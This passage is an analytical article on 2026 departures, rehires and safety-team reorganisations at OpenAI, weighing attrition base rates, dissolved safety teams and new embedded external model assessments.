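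An earlier dismissal is equally hard to judge. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica in ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". If OpenAI actually fired her for opposing the product, her case would support the claim about products and safety more directly than almost any resignation.

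### People who returned, and people who joined

Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. All three had worked there before helping to found Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Their return counts against a simple pattern of departures, because a company that researchers were fleeing would struggle to recruit people who had worked there and knew it well.

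It is weak evidence about exploratory research, though. According to Fortune (2026), Zoph would report to Simo, who ran the applications business, and the other two would report to Zoph. Murati also told her staff that the start-up had fired Zoph, so he may not have been as free to stay as to leave. He became OpenAI's head of enterprise sales and left again in June, after five months.

The recruitment of safety researchers is better evidence. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. All three knew the field well and could have found work elsewhere, and in their letter they describe OpenAI's openness as part of what made it special. OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run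 its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Safety specialists evidently thought the work there was worthwhile, at least until September.

### Departures at rival laboratories

OpenAI's competitors lost prominent people over the same period. Two co-founders of xAI left in the week Hitzig resigned, and by then half of its founding members had gone. In June Fortune reported defections from Google DeepMind. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, the same day as Hitzig. He gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA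 carried in Ukrainian.

Anthropic relies far less than OpenAI on a consumer chatbot, yet Sharma and Coxon sounded much like Robinson. That suggests a cause common to the leading laboratories, such as the speed of the competition, though the problem could still be worse at OpenAI than elsewhere.

### How many exits would be normal

A list of well-known people who have left can look alarming at almost any large AI company. OpenAI has roughly 4,000 staff, 500 of them in research. If 5% left in a year, a low rate for a technology company, about 200 people would go, including about 25 from research. Reporters could fill a long article with those 25 departures even if nothing unusual had happened.

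Wealth makes departures more likely. OpenAI recently bought back shares from its employees, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million, including some who weren't in leadership. Someone with that much money can retire or start a company, so a wave of departures after a buyback may have little to do with policy. But the money also makes it easier for people to resign over objections they already had.

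Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring alone can produce this, so his remark is not by itself evidence of heavy turnover. If a company has grown tenfold since someone joined, at least nine-tenths of its staff arrived later, even if nobody has left.

Retention rates would be more informative than names or anecdotes. The most useful would be the share of people hired in a given year who were still at OpenAI two years later, calculated separately for exploratory research, language models, safety and products. If exploratory researchers left much faster than staff working on language models, the critics would have strong evidence, especially if Google and Anthropic showed no such gap. OpenAI doesn't publish figures like these. It may disclose some information about staff as part of its planned share listing, but probably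 not in this much detail.

Counting only departures also misses people who object but stay. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. That is about a tenth of the staff and many times the number who resigned in public protest.

The press also tends to find patterns. In November 2026, *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守*, an article on the large Chinese news site 凤凰网, presented two departures as signs of fading confidence in OpenAI. Xi Yin had left about five months after news of his hiring, and Wang Ruochen, who had led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature, was leaving and reportedly returning to China. Neither had complained about how OpenAI treated research.

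### The teams that lost their leaders

The share of leavers who worked on safety is more striking than the number. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed seven people who had left. Four of them had led work on safety, ethics or OpenAI's mission: Heidecke, Achiam, Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal. If such leaders made up a fifth of OpenAI's senior staff and exits were random, the chance that at least four of seven leavers would come from this group would be about 3%, or 17% if they made up a third.

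These odds are somewhat exaggerated. Reporters who cover AI look out for safety-related departures, and a single reorganisation can lead to several departures, so the seven weren't independent. One of Axios's sources saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some, but an anonymous source close to a company preparing to sell shares has reason to prefer that explanation.

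The fate of the teams points the same way as the exits:

| Team | Its job | What OpenAI did | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control AI more capable than people | Dissolved it in May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike had just left |
| AGI Readiness | Study how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Dissolved it in October 2024 | Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's stated mission | Dissolved it in early 2026 | Achiam became chief futurist, then left |
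| Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | Spread its work across other teams in July 2026 | Scandinaro moved to a narrower role |

Mission Alignment was smaller and less technical than its name suggests. Its seven employees all moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI disputes the last row. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded Preparedness, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times, which first reported the change, has not withdrawn its story. The newspaper and OpenAI agree on most of the arrangement but disagree about whether Preparedness is still a team.

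The order of events changed between 2024 and 2026. Sutskever, Leike and Brundage chose to leave, and OpenAI then closed or absorbed their teams. Achiam and Heidecke left after the company had reorganised their work. Reorganisation is therefore a more plausible cause of the later exits than of the earlier ones, either because the two men disagreed with it or because it made their jobs less interesting.

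### Who now oversees safety and research

In July, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, and by August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety. Some coverage of Robinson's resignation, including Yicai's, wrongly said he held that job.

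Chen's reason for the merger, according to the memo WIRED reported on, was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. Safety staff who work inside the research organisation can raise a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix. Critics in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reply that such a team has less independence and less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately.

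Splitting up the Preparedness work involves a similar trade-off. Specialists in biological risk who sit with the engineers may notice dangers sooner, and engineers can't as easily treat the assessment as somebody else's problem. But when one team was responsible for the overall assessment, regulators and employees knew whose job it was to say that a model was too dangerous. The new arrangement did not stop OpenAI from acting on a warning in early August, when it slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold.

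Research leadership hardly changed. Chen and Pachocki both kept their posts, so someone who wants compute for an unusual idea has to persuade the same two people as in 2025. Chen's organisation gained the safety teams and later the robotics researchers. A safety researcher who wants a launch delayed therefore now works under the executive responsible for producing the model. On the commercial side, Brockman took a larger role after Simo's exit, and Dali Rajic replaced Denise Dresser as chief revenue officer.

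Outsiders gained one new source of information on 16 November, when OpenAI began letting four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for their secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. The three dismissed researchers had urged the company to keep its promise of such access and feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse not to.

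The assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If OpenAI lets them publish unwelcome findings, they could show whether Robinson was right about the level of care. Their remit doesn't cover how Chen and Pachocki divide compute among research projects, so they are unlikely to learn whether Tworek's proposal was considered fairly.
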